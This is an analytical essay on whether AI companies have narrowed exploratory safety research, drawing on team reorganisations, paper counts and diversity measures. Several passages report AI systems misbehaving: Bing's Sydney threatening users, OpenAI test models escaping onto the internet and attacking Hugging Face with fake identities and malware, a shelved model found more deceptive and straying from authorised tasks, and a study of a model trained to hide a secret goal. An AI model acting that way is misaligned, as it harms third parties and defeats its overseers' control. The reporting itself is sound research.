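Safety work for product releases has clear commercial benefits. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked at three reasons for a company to do safety research: reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its models. A more robust model would avoid embarrassments like the one in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an alter ego called Sydney that threatened users. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. Customers can also give a dependable model jobs in which mistakes would be expensive.

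Regulation seems to affect what companies talk about, too. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared the websites, technical documents and chatbot answers of four developers. All four wrote a good deal about safety but less about voluntary matters such as accountability and explaining a model's decisions.

Hiring is another incentive. Ahmed and Jia argue in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (2024) that companies commit to responsible-AI principles because the scientists they want to hire care about them. However, committing to principles costs much less than funding a research team.

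Alignment research on current models often has commercial value too. Researchers first developed training on human ratings as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods like this, which work now, over speculative ones such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

Exploratory safety research offers a company much less than safety research on its current products. If several companies' AI systems interact and cause an accident, nobody may know whom to blame, so no single company has much reason to study such accidents. Research on preventing AI systems from seeking power could make them worse at the long, independent tasks that customers pay for. A company that shows how its own models might deceive people may increase its legal risk, because a court could more easily find it negligent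 later.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $75 million research project would lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 1 in 10,000. The project is worth $100 million to society but at most $50 million to the shareholders of a company worth $500 billion, so they would do better to refuse it. They have even less reason to pay if a rival could cause the same accident anyway.

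Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, accepts that commercial incentives encourage some safety work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he argues that these incentives are weakest for risks that are new, ambiguous, widely spread, or very unlikely but enormous. Exploratory safety research mostly deals with risks like these.

Exploratory safety research is not always easy to distinguish from work on current products. In its weak-to-strong experiment, OpenAI's superalignment team used models the company already had to study an exploratory question about future systems. A company can also present ordinary product testing as preparation for more powerful AI. Team names are therefore a poor guide to what research a lab has stopped doing.

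### OpenAI's teams after superalignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world could manage increasingly capable AI. The teams Brundage led had also done more immediate work. They started the programme in which outsiders try to make OpenAI's models misbehave, and led the work on the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks.

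Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He wanted to be more independent and felt he had already told its executives and board most of what he thought they needed to do. He also had too little time for research he considered important, and found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too much for him.

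OpenAI then broke up the team. Its economists went to work for the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined various teams. Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment.

His account only weakly supports the commercial explanation. He chose to leave, praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety and encouraged others to work there. But he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, OpenAI disbanded its dedicated readiness team even though they agreed that the company was not ready.

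Mission Alignment lasted until February 2026. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's six or seven members and called this routine restructuring. A spokesperson said they would do similar work in their new jobs. Achiam became chief futurist, a role studying how the world will respond to AGI, but had left the company by August. Any AGI Readiness project that had followed him would by then have had to move for the third time in less than two years.

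Mission Alignment's job was largely to explain OpenAI's goals to staff and the public, so closing it probably ended little research. Achiam's later role as chief futurist was closer to exploratory safety research, and it lasted about six months.

The Preparedness team, by contrast, did mostly work on model releases, assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designing ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

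OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded Preparedness, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two accounts largely agree on who does the work. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over the separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

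Greg Brockman described the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for this, because a central safety team can write warnings that nobody acts on, whereas a specialist who works beside the engineers can get a model changed. But each specialist sees only one kind of risk, and may work for a team with a product to release.

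In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company considered critical. Someone at OpenAI therefore still had the authority to delay a product over a catastrophic risk. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

The Preparedness change followed a larger reorganisation. Stan (2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month, according to Axios. Safety research at OpenAI is now best described as absorbed into its research organisation, where exploratory safety projects, like robotics, have to compete for compute with work on better models.

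Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI. That work is probably more exploratory than his old job, so the reorganisation did not move everyone toward product work.

### How many people work on long-term safety?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the others had left one at a time and that he thought people were "individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on research into AGI's risks and said the communications and lobbying staff had more influence over what others could publish.

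Kokotajlo's estimate is compatible with the 200 or so safety staff that Zico Kolter mentioned in his testimony, because Kokotajlo was counting specialists in the risks of future AI, while Kolter seems to have included everyone who works on safety. OpenAI may have far more safety staff than it did in 2024 and still have fewer people doing exploratory safety research.

Kokotajlo's estimate has limits. He had already left OpenAI and strongly disagreed with its direction. He also acknowledged that some former superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. A smaller specialist group therefore did not mean all its work had stopped.

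A lab might also cut this research because it expects little from it. In 2024, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all expected AGI to be decades away and thought people exaggerated its threat. But OpenAI cannot easily use this argument, because it was telling the public that AGI was close and had called the control of superintelligence an urgent problem in 2023.

Pre-release safety testing was also under time pressure in 2024. Staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). A company has commercial reasons both to test a model and to finish testing quickly.

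### Findings that could embarrass a product

Some exploratory safety research is about people who use AI today. An AI company has the best data for this work but may not like the results.

For example, when Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team, he suggested that it was drifting toward promotion. An economist at an AI company might find that its products make workers more productive, which would help sales, or that they reduce wages, which would help its critics. The company could give a misleading picture without falsifying anything, by being quicker to fund or publish research that helps sales.

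OpenAI has continued its economic research. According to the company, its economic research team brings in university economists part-time to lead their own studies. OpenAI has also advertised for economists who can study employment, wages and productivity. Cunningham's complaint was about impartiality, which outsiders can hardly judge without knowing what the team decided not to publish.

Tom Cunningham now works at METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to his staff profile, he works on its measures of AI ability and models how AI might improve itself. He previously co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, which would be hard to do as well without the company's records.

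Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team and spent her last year there studying how ChatGPT should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness. The work was urgent because some people, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cites OpenAI figures from autumn 2025, which suggest that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

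OpenAI published those figures, so it was willing to release some findings that made its product look bad. But a company that depends on people returning to its chatbot has a conflict of interest when it studies whether they return too often. The people who called Vallone's job "impossible" did not say whether they blamed this conflict, a lack of resources or the difficulty of the problem itself.

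Vallone now works for Jan Leike on Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her expertise stayed within the industry, but she no longer has access to ChatGPT users' conversations.

### What companies publish about safety

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, found 80 relevant papers, and put each one in the category that fitted it best.

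| Topic | Papers | Main commercial benefit or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models later |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Models that customers can use for riskier jobs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
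| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| New designs meant to be safe from the start | 2 | Little benefit soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps comply with privacy law |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 1 | Possible legal and publicity risk |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Useful, but responsibility is unclear |
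| Containing models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity or regulatory benefit |

The first four topics account for 86% of the papers, and the topics with the weakest commercial case have very few. But the number of papers doesn't always match a topic's commercial value. Only three papers were about honesty, which would be very valuable to customers, and interpretability had the second most papers although its benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect the company's history and values more than its commercial interests.

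The count also excludes work that companies kept private, and companies may be especially likely to keep honesty research private because it makes models better. It leaves out relevant DeepMind work on how AI systems cooperate because the papers did not meet the search criteria. It gives only one total for 31 months, so it cannot show whether exploratory safety research was growing or shrinking.

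Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered a longer period and more organisations. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

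On this measure, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', although the universities published about twice as many safety papers in total. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias in models that people were already using.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of these risks. The share of each group's papers on each risk shows where companies and universities differ most.

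| Risk or setting | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and gaming of rewards | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. This fits the commercial explanation well, because wrong answers directly harm paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The row on flattery and persuasion fits less well, because companies had as much reason to avoid that subject but studied it about as often as universities did. However, none of those papers, from either group, covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, the problem Vallone was working on.

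These rates are based on small numbers of papers, only eight in the case of the companies' figure for misinformation. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. Google wrote almost two-thirds of all the company papers, so the results reflect its research more than that of OpenAI or Anthropic, which had just over 60 papers each.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the collection on moderation and filtering, although every large chatbot company depends on both. Companies evidently do a lot of release work that they never write up. A count of papers can therefore make a lab's safety research look more exploratory than it is.

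Delaney and colleagues worry that companies neglect speculative work on future systems. Strauss and colleagues worry that companies neglect the harm their products already do, partly because they are preoccupied with catastrophic future risks. Both concerns can be justified because most of the safety research companies publish consists of experiments on current models before release, with little theory about future AI or study of real users.

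*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study that looks beyond the frontier labs. It collected scientific papers from 2010 to 2022 for 1,771 companies that held an American AI patent. Of the 519 that had published AI research, only 34.5%, or about 179, had published anything on responsible AI, meaning research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects.

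Ahmed and colleagues identified these papers by training software on work from three specialist conferences. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found 92.4% correct. An error rate of 7.6% is high for a subject this rare, but a keyword search and a separate language model produced the same pattern. The 100 leading companies published less responsible-AI research, relative to the rest of their AI work, than the 100 leading universities. The companies' papers also covered fewer topics, with less on moral questions and the environment.

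Google, Microsoft and IBM were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the specialist conferences had an author at a company. The average for 519 companies, most of which have never trained a frontier model, is therefore a poor guide to the labs that have. The data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the race that followed.

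Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' patents rarely cite research on responsible AI. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that companies publish more science when their own inventors use it. If responsible-AI research seldom leads to inventions, a company has little commercial reason to do more of it, except to please regulators, customers or potential employees.

A newer count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), measures safety and ethics research in 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It tracks the field by year and conference rather than by company, so it cannot show what the labs dropped. It does show that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, grew from 1,898 accepted papers in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025. A safety topic would have needed almost three times as many papers there to keep the same share.

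### What Anthropic's research shows

Anthropic sells its models to the same customers as OpenAI, yet it publishes research that commercial incentives do not favour, such as work on models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study deception safely. Delaney and colleagues expected most companies to avoid this work, but noted that Anthropic had pioneered it and might continue.

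Anthropic continued to do exploratory safety research. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams to find out what the goal was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. The researchers used a current model to prepare for a future problem, an AI system that hides its goals.

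In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had worked as alignment researchers and reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. In 2023, OpenAI had planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Leike said he would continue this kind of research when he moved to Anthropic. Part of the superalignment plan has therefore continued at a rival company after OpenAI's team ended.

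This is good evidence that a lab can sell products and still do ambitious safety research, but weaker evidence that labs will protect exploratory safety research in general. Anthropic's alignment and interpretability work mostly uses language models like those it sells, so understanding them better could improve its products. The automated researchers also worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. If such agents make measurable problems much cheaper to study, labs may shift effort toward them and away from problems that nobody can measure yet.

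### When future problems become current ones

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less exploratory in 2025 and gave scientific reasons. Its researchers had hoped to work out in detail how a neural network produces its answers. One of their main tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In March 2025, the team reported that these tools were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler detector trained on the same activity, and said it was giving research on them lower priority.

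In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress toward a complete understanding of neural networks had disappointed them. They now preferred to start from a safety problem, use the simplest method that might work and check the result on a task they could measure. They still allowed open-ended exploration, but wanted researchers to limit it and then test whether it had produced anything useful.

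A better detector for harmful requests would also help Google sell Gemini, so scientific and commercial reasons favor the same decision, as they did in Jerry Tworek's dispute at OpenAI. But here the researchers argued for the change and published evidence against their own earlier method, which makes the scientific explanation more convincing than it would be if a manager had refused them compute.

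AI progress has also turned some exploratory questions into practical ones. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to study power-seeking more once their models became capable of it. Two years later, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face used fake identities and planted malicious software, and nobody noticed for months. A researcher who spent 2022 thinking about how an AI system might escape its developers could now do much the same work when testing a product.

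In another example, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling its planned October release. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Giving up a flagship release while competing with Anthropic and Google is expensive, so the decision is strong evidence that safety work on releases influences what OpenAI does. The alignment tests also depend on ideas about deceptive AI that researchers developed when the danger was still mostly theoretical.

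This explains part of the shift from future systems to current models without assuming that labs lost interest in the original problem, but it doesn't explain the decline of research on questions that never become tests a model can pass or fail. A lab can release a model without knowing how governments should prepare for AGI or how a country should tax an economy in which AI does much of the work. Brundage wanted to study both questions and decided he could do so better outside OpenAI.

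## What do publication records show?

Outsiders can count a lab's papers and sort them by topic, though they cannot see how it divides its chips and staff. The studies that compare companies with universities all find that companies publish on a narrower range of AI topics. Researchers disagree about whether the field as a whole has narrowed, partly because the answer depends on how finely they divide the topics. Labs have also become more secretive, so their papers reveal less about their work than they did ten years ago.

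### How to measure a narrowing portfolio

Thematic diversity depends on how many topics a body of research covers and how evenly it covers them. A common measure is Shannon entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematics of information:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Each p is one topic's share of the total, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one topic makes up the whole total and highest when all topics have equal shares.

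Entropy (H) is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of topics, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power H. A lab that divides its budget equally among four topics has four effective topics. A lab that spends 97% on one topic and 1% on each of the other three has about 1.2.

Suppose a lab works on six subjects, and its budget grows tenfold from 100 units to 1,000.

| Research line | Early share | Later share | Early spending | Later spending |
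|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 30% | 70% | 30 | 700 |
| Vision | 15% | 8% | 15 | 80 |
| Robotics | 15% | 4% | 15 | 40 |
| Games | 20% | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Science | 10% | 6% | 10 | 60 |
| Safety | 10% | 10% | 10 | 100 |

Robotics adds −0.15 × ln 0.15, or about 0.28, to the early entropy. All six lines give a total of 1.71, or about 5.5 effective topics. The later shares give an entropy of 1.06, or about 2.9 effective topics.

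The portfolio has narrowed by almost half, but no research line has lost funding. Spending on robotics rose from 15 units to 40, and even spending on games stayed at 20.

The result also depends on how researchers define a topic. If they split language into topics that each take 10% of the lab's budget, there are three language topics at first and seven later. With this definition, the effective number of topics rises from 7.7 to 11.2, so the same spending looks like a broader portfolio.

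The Rao-Stirling index deals with this problem by accounting for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares and the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. If the small language topics are only 0.1 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart, the index falls from 0.81 to 0.53. The narrowing is visible again, but someone still has to decide how far apart the topics are.

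### Topic diversity up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used all three kinds of evidence: the number of topics, their shares and the distances between them. They started with 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or without formal publication. About 89,000 of these were in AI and machine learning categories. The team found technical terms that were unusually common in those papers, then searched the rest of the collection for papers that used them heavily.

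A computer program then sorted the AI papers by topic. It linked words that appeared in the same abstracts and divided the resulting network into clusters, each treated as a topic. The team removed 193 of the 750 topics because they were too general or too hard to interpret. Each paper could belong partly to several topics.

Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance, using Shannon entropy and a related index, shows how evenly papers are spread across topics.
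- The Rao-Stirling index combines balance with the distance between topics.
- Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. A field could score well on it even if almost everyone worked on the same thing, as long as the few remaining papers covered very different subjects.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as researchers began to use deep learning (large neural networks trained on a lot of data) for many new purposes. Both levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were similar when the team used a broader definition of AI, a different topic program, or the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline after 2017.

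The main finding is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Diversity clearly stopped growing, but the evidence that it fell is less consistent.

Klinger and colleagues compared companies with universities and other institutions by repeatedly drawing random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, because a larger collection would cover more topics. Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, vision, search, recommendations, advertising and the hardware for training large models. Universities did relatively more work on medicine, law, ethics and AI methods other than deep learning.

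Companies also specialised in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. The method had few commercial uses at the time, so the companies' products do not fully explain their narrower range of research.

The difference is less clear between individual organisations. The team compared 188 organisations that had at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published between 2018 and 2020. Companies' research was usually narrower, but the gap was statistically significant in only five of 18 versions of the calculation. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. Some of the gap between companies and universities may therefore reflect a difference between the institutions that lead the field and the rest.

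Individual organisations also tended to become slightly more diverse over these years, even as the field levelled off. This can happen when they all add the same subjects. Suppose one lab studies only language and another only robotics. If each then divides its work equally between both subjects, each lab goes from one effective topic to two, but the field as a whole still has two. A study of the whole field therefore cannot show whether any particular lab has narrowed.

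Companies may influence what others study. Their papers averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for papers without a company author, and 60% had a university co-author. Klinger and colleagues did not test whether this influence caused the levelling-off, and their data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

### Newer studies disagree

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and measures how unevenly they are spread. This inequality fell until about 2012 and has risen since, which the paper attributes to deep learning overshadowing other subjects. The paper presents this as consistent with Klinger's finding. The two agree on the direction but not the timing, because Klinger and colleagues found that diversity was still growing strongly between 2012 and 2017.

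*Paper Espresso* (2026) found no narrowing. Its system gives each paper about three topic labels, with 6,673 different labels in all. The monthly entropy of these labels stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics.

This is weaker evidence of lasting diversity than it appears, because monthly entropy ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, or from about 120 effective topics to almost 390. The topic labels are also very specific, and in the earlier example, dividing language into small topics made a lab seem to broaden. Thousands of people could move into language models without reducing the entropy, as long as they worked on enough different aspects of them.

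The gap in topic variety between companies and universities has held up better. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also uses Shannon entropy and finds that university papers cover more varied topics than company papers in every field of AI it examined. Joint papers by companies and universities resembled company papers. A university group may take on its partner's interests, or companies may choose partners who already share theirs.

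Recent counts by topic show how much the field still covers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) classified about 258,000 AI publications from 2024, often giving one paper several labels:

| Topic | Publications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,900 |
| Computer vision | 118,500 |
| Pattern recognition | 59,100 |
| Natural language processing | 53,000 |
| Generative AI | 34,200 |
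| Knowledge-based systems | 20,600 |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,500 |
| Systems of several agents | 14,000 |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 |
| Robotics | 5,000 |

These figures give about 6.2 effective topics out of ten. The categories are so broad that a paper on a new language model and one on predicting house prices could both count as machine learning. But researchers still publish thousands of papers a year on older approaches such as logic and evolutionary computation, so the subjects that frontier labs drop don't disappear from AI research.

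A topic's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers on it rises. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but their number rose from about 120 to about 720 because the conferences grew tenfold.

### How much AI research companies do

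Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* summarises the best-known figures, which Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published in 2023. At ten leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had at least one company author in 2000 and 38% did in 2020. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

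A company could therefore influence which problems the field worked on even though universities still wrote most of the papers. The effect is probably strongest where research needs many chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that university-only teams write a smaller share of the papers on topics where abstracts mention computing power more often.

Companies' share of papers has since stopped rising on several measures. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion of conference papers with a company author had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of papers involving companies had generally risen in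 most of the subfields it studied.

A company's share of AI papers can fall simply because everyone else publishes more. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), researchers posted about 1,000 AI papers a month to arXiv in early 2021 and more than 4,000 a month by mid-2025. If a lab posted 20 papers every month, its share would have fallen from about 2% to less than 0.5%.

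Most company papers also have authors from outside the company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a company author on 28% of the language-processing papers it examined, but companies alone wrote 2.7%. If a lab stops working with universities, its paper count can fall sharply even if its own researchers do as much research as before.

Paper counts for each company vary widely with the method. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from papers at leading conferences, and its ranking appears to cover joint work with universities. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 papers, Alibaba 544, the rest of Microsoft 407, Meta 98 and Google 57. Google was one of the most active companies in Klinger's larger collection, so its low position in this ranking probably reflects the method more than how much research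 it does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten.

Stanford HAI gives a clearer picture of companies' changing role because it counts both papers and models. Companies wrote 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, but in 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI considered notable. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, and universities working alone produced one.

Over the same period, the number of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers written by companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. These figures seem to leave out joint papers, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The list may also change as newer papers gather citations. Even so, companies were building nearly all the leading models while writing fewer of the most-cited papers. They were evidently still doing research, so they must have left much of it unpublished.

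### What the labs stopped publishing

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size and a description of its training. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, included the model's exam results but gave no details of its size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had fully open training code as had private code.

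Reported parameter counts can make it look as if models have stopped growing, because the labs with the largest models no longer report them. The reported counts have stayed near one trillion for about three years, but the computing power used in training, which outsiders can estimate, has continued to rise.

Google DeepMind also began to hold back scientific papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes this to an April 2025 Financial Times report that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The scientists said that stricter reviews and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed approval from several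 people.

DeepMind blocked the publication of some papers, including ones with sensitive details of Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind would not need to hide a poor test result to protect a method from rivals, so some of these decisions seem to have been about reputation.

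Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. OpenAI used that paper to build GPT-3. A former DeepMind researcher said the company now cared more about products and less about sharing results for the public good.

DeepMind still published some unfavourable results under the restrictions. In March 2025, days before the Financial Times article, its interpretability team reported disappointing results from its own sparse autoencoders. But those results concerned a research tool, and they did not help a competitor or suggest that Gemini was worse than ChatGPT.

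### Why fewer papers may not mean less research

A paper appears only if a lab does the research, someone writes it up and a manager approves it. Suppose a lab has 200 projects a year. Its researchers want to publish half of them, and managers approve 80% of those papers, so the lab publishes 80. If the count then falls to 40, the cause could be any of these:

| What changed | Projects | Share written up | Share approved | Papers |
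|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 50% | 80% | 80 |
| Less research | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Fewer authors who want to publish | 200 | 25% | 80% | 40 |
| More secrecy | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |

The causes can also reinforce one another. A researcher who expects months of reviews may not bother to write a paper. Others leave for places where they can publish more freely. Miles Brundage, for example, left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing. The people who remain may care less about publishing, so the number of papers can keep falling even if the rules stay the same.

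Delaying papers lowers a lab's annual output only temporarily, unlike banning them outright. Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and starts holding 40 of each year's papers for six months. It publishes 80 in the first year, then 100 a year again. A six-month wait alone therefore cannot explain a fall that lasts for several years.

Secrecy also distorts the published mix of topics, because a lab has most reason to hide the work closest to its products. The lab in the earlier six-subject example went from 5.5 effective topics to 2.9. Suppose it at first published the same share of its work in every subject, but later published only 10% of its language research and 80% of everything else. Language would then make up 23% of its published work, despite taking 70% of the budget. A study of its papers would find 5.4 effective topics and miss nearly all of the narrowing.

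There is some evidence of this kind of selection. Since 2018, company papers at the five conferences have more often included details that help others repeat an experiment, such as how the authors divided their data. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research, and that the code and data may no longer give the company an advantage. If so, a frontier lab's published work could look more open and exploratory as its unpublished work became more commercial.

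Publication records can also make a lab's research look narrower than it is. For example, a lab might keep a promising robotics method secret while still publishing on language models to attract new staff.

### What other records can add

Tracking staff moves is often the best way to find out whether a research line has ended. Papers name their authors, so anyone can check where those people work later and what they do. The Financial Times did this for the AlphaFold team, as PYMNTS reported. If a paper's authors are still in the same team but have stopped publishing, the lab is more likely to be keeping the work secret than to have ended it. If most of them have moved to product work, the lab has probably ended or absorbed the research. This method misses people who never appeared on a paper, and someone with a new job title may still be doing the same work.

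Job adverts show what a lab plans to do next. OpenAI's robotics vacancies, for example, suggested that it had not given up the subject when it disbanded its robotics team. But an advert may stay online after a company has changed its plans, and an advert for "general research" gives little information about the topic.

Patents can show that a company is working on something it has not described in a paper. Stanford HAI compares countries by the kinds of technology in their AI patents, and found that Denmark's were unusually concentrated in wind power and other energy technology. The same method could measure how varied a company's patents are. But patents appear late and are more likely to cover inventions close to a product. A company also has to describe an invention to patent it, so a lab that wants to keep a training method secret may not apply. At DuPont, a fall in papers and a rise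 in patents suggested a shift from research to development. The same pattern at an AI lab would be harder to interpret, because much of the lab's most valuable knowledge may not appear in either papers or patents.

How a lab divides its compute is the closest measure of its research portfolio, since a research line without chips cannot run large experiments. Company filings and Epoch AI's estimates show roughly how much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers. They rarely break down the research share by subject, although outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost of training a particular model, such as MiniMax's video model.

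These records can help to explain a fall in a lab's robotics papers, for example:

| Cause | Robotics staff | Job adverts | Compute for robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less research | Leave or move to other subjects | Become rare | Falls |
| More secrecy | Mostly stay | Continue | Stays level or rises |
| Fewer authors who want to publish | Regular authors leave, others stay | Continue | Stays level |

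Robotics work is hardest to recognise when it has been absorbed into a general-model team, because the staff may have new titles, the job adverts may no longer mention robots, and the compute may be counted as training for the main model. The abilities of the lab's next models are a better clue, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's unexpected skill with robots.

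## Does the narrowing slow the field, or does the work move elsewhere?

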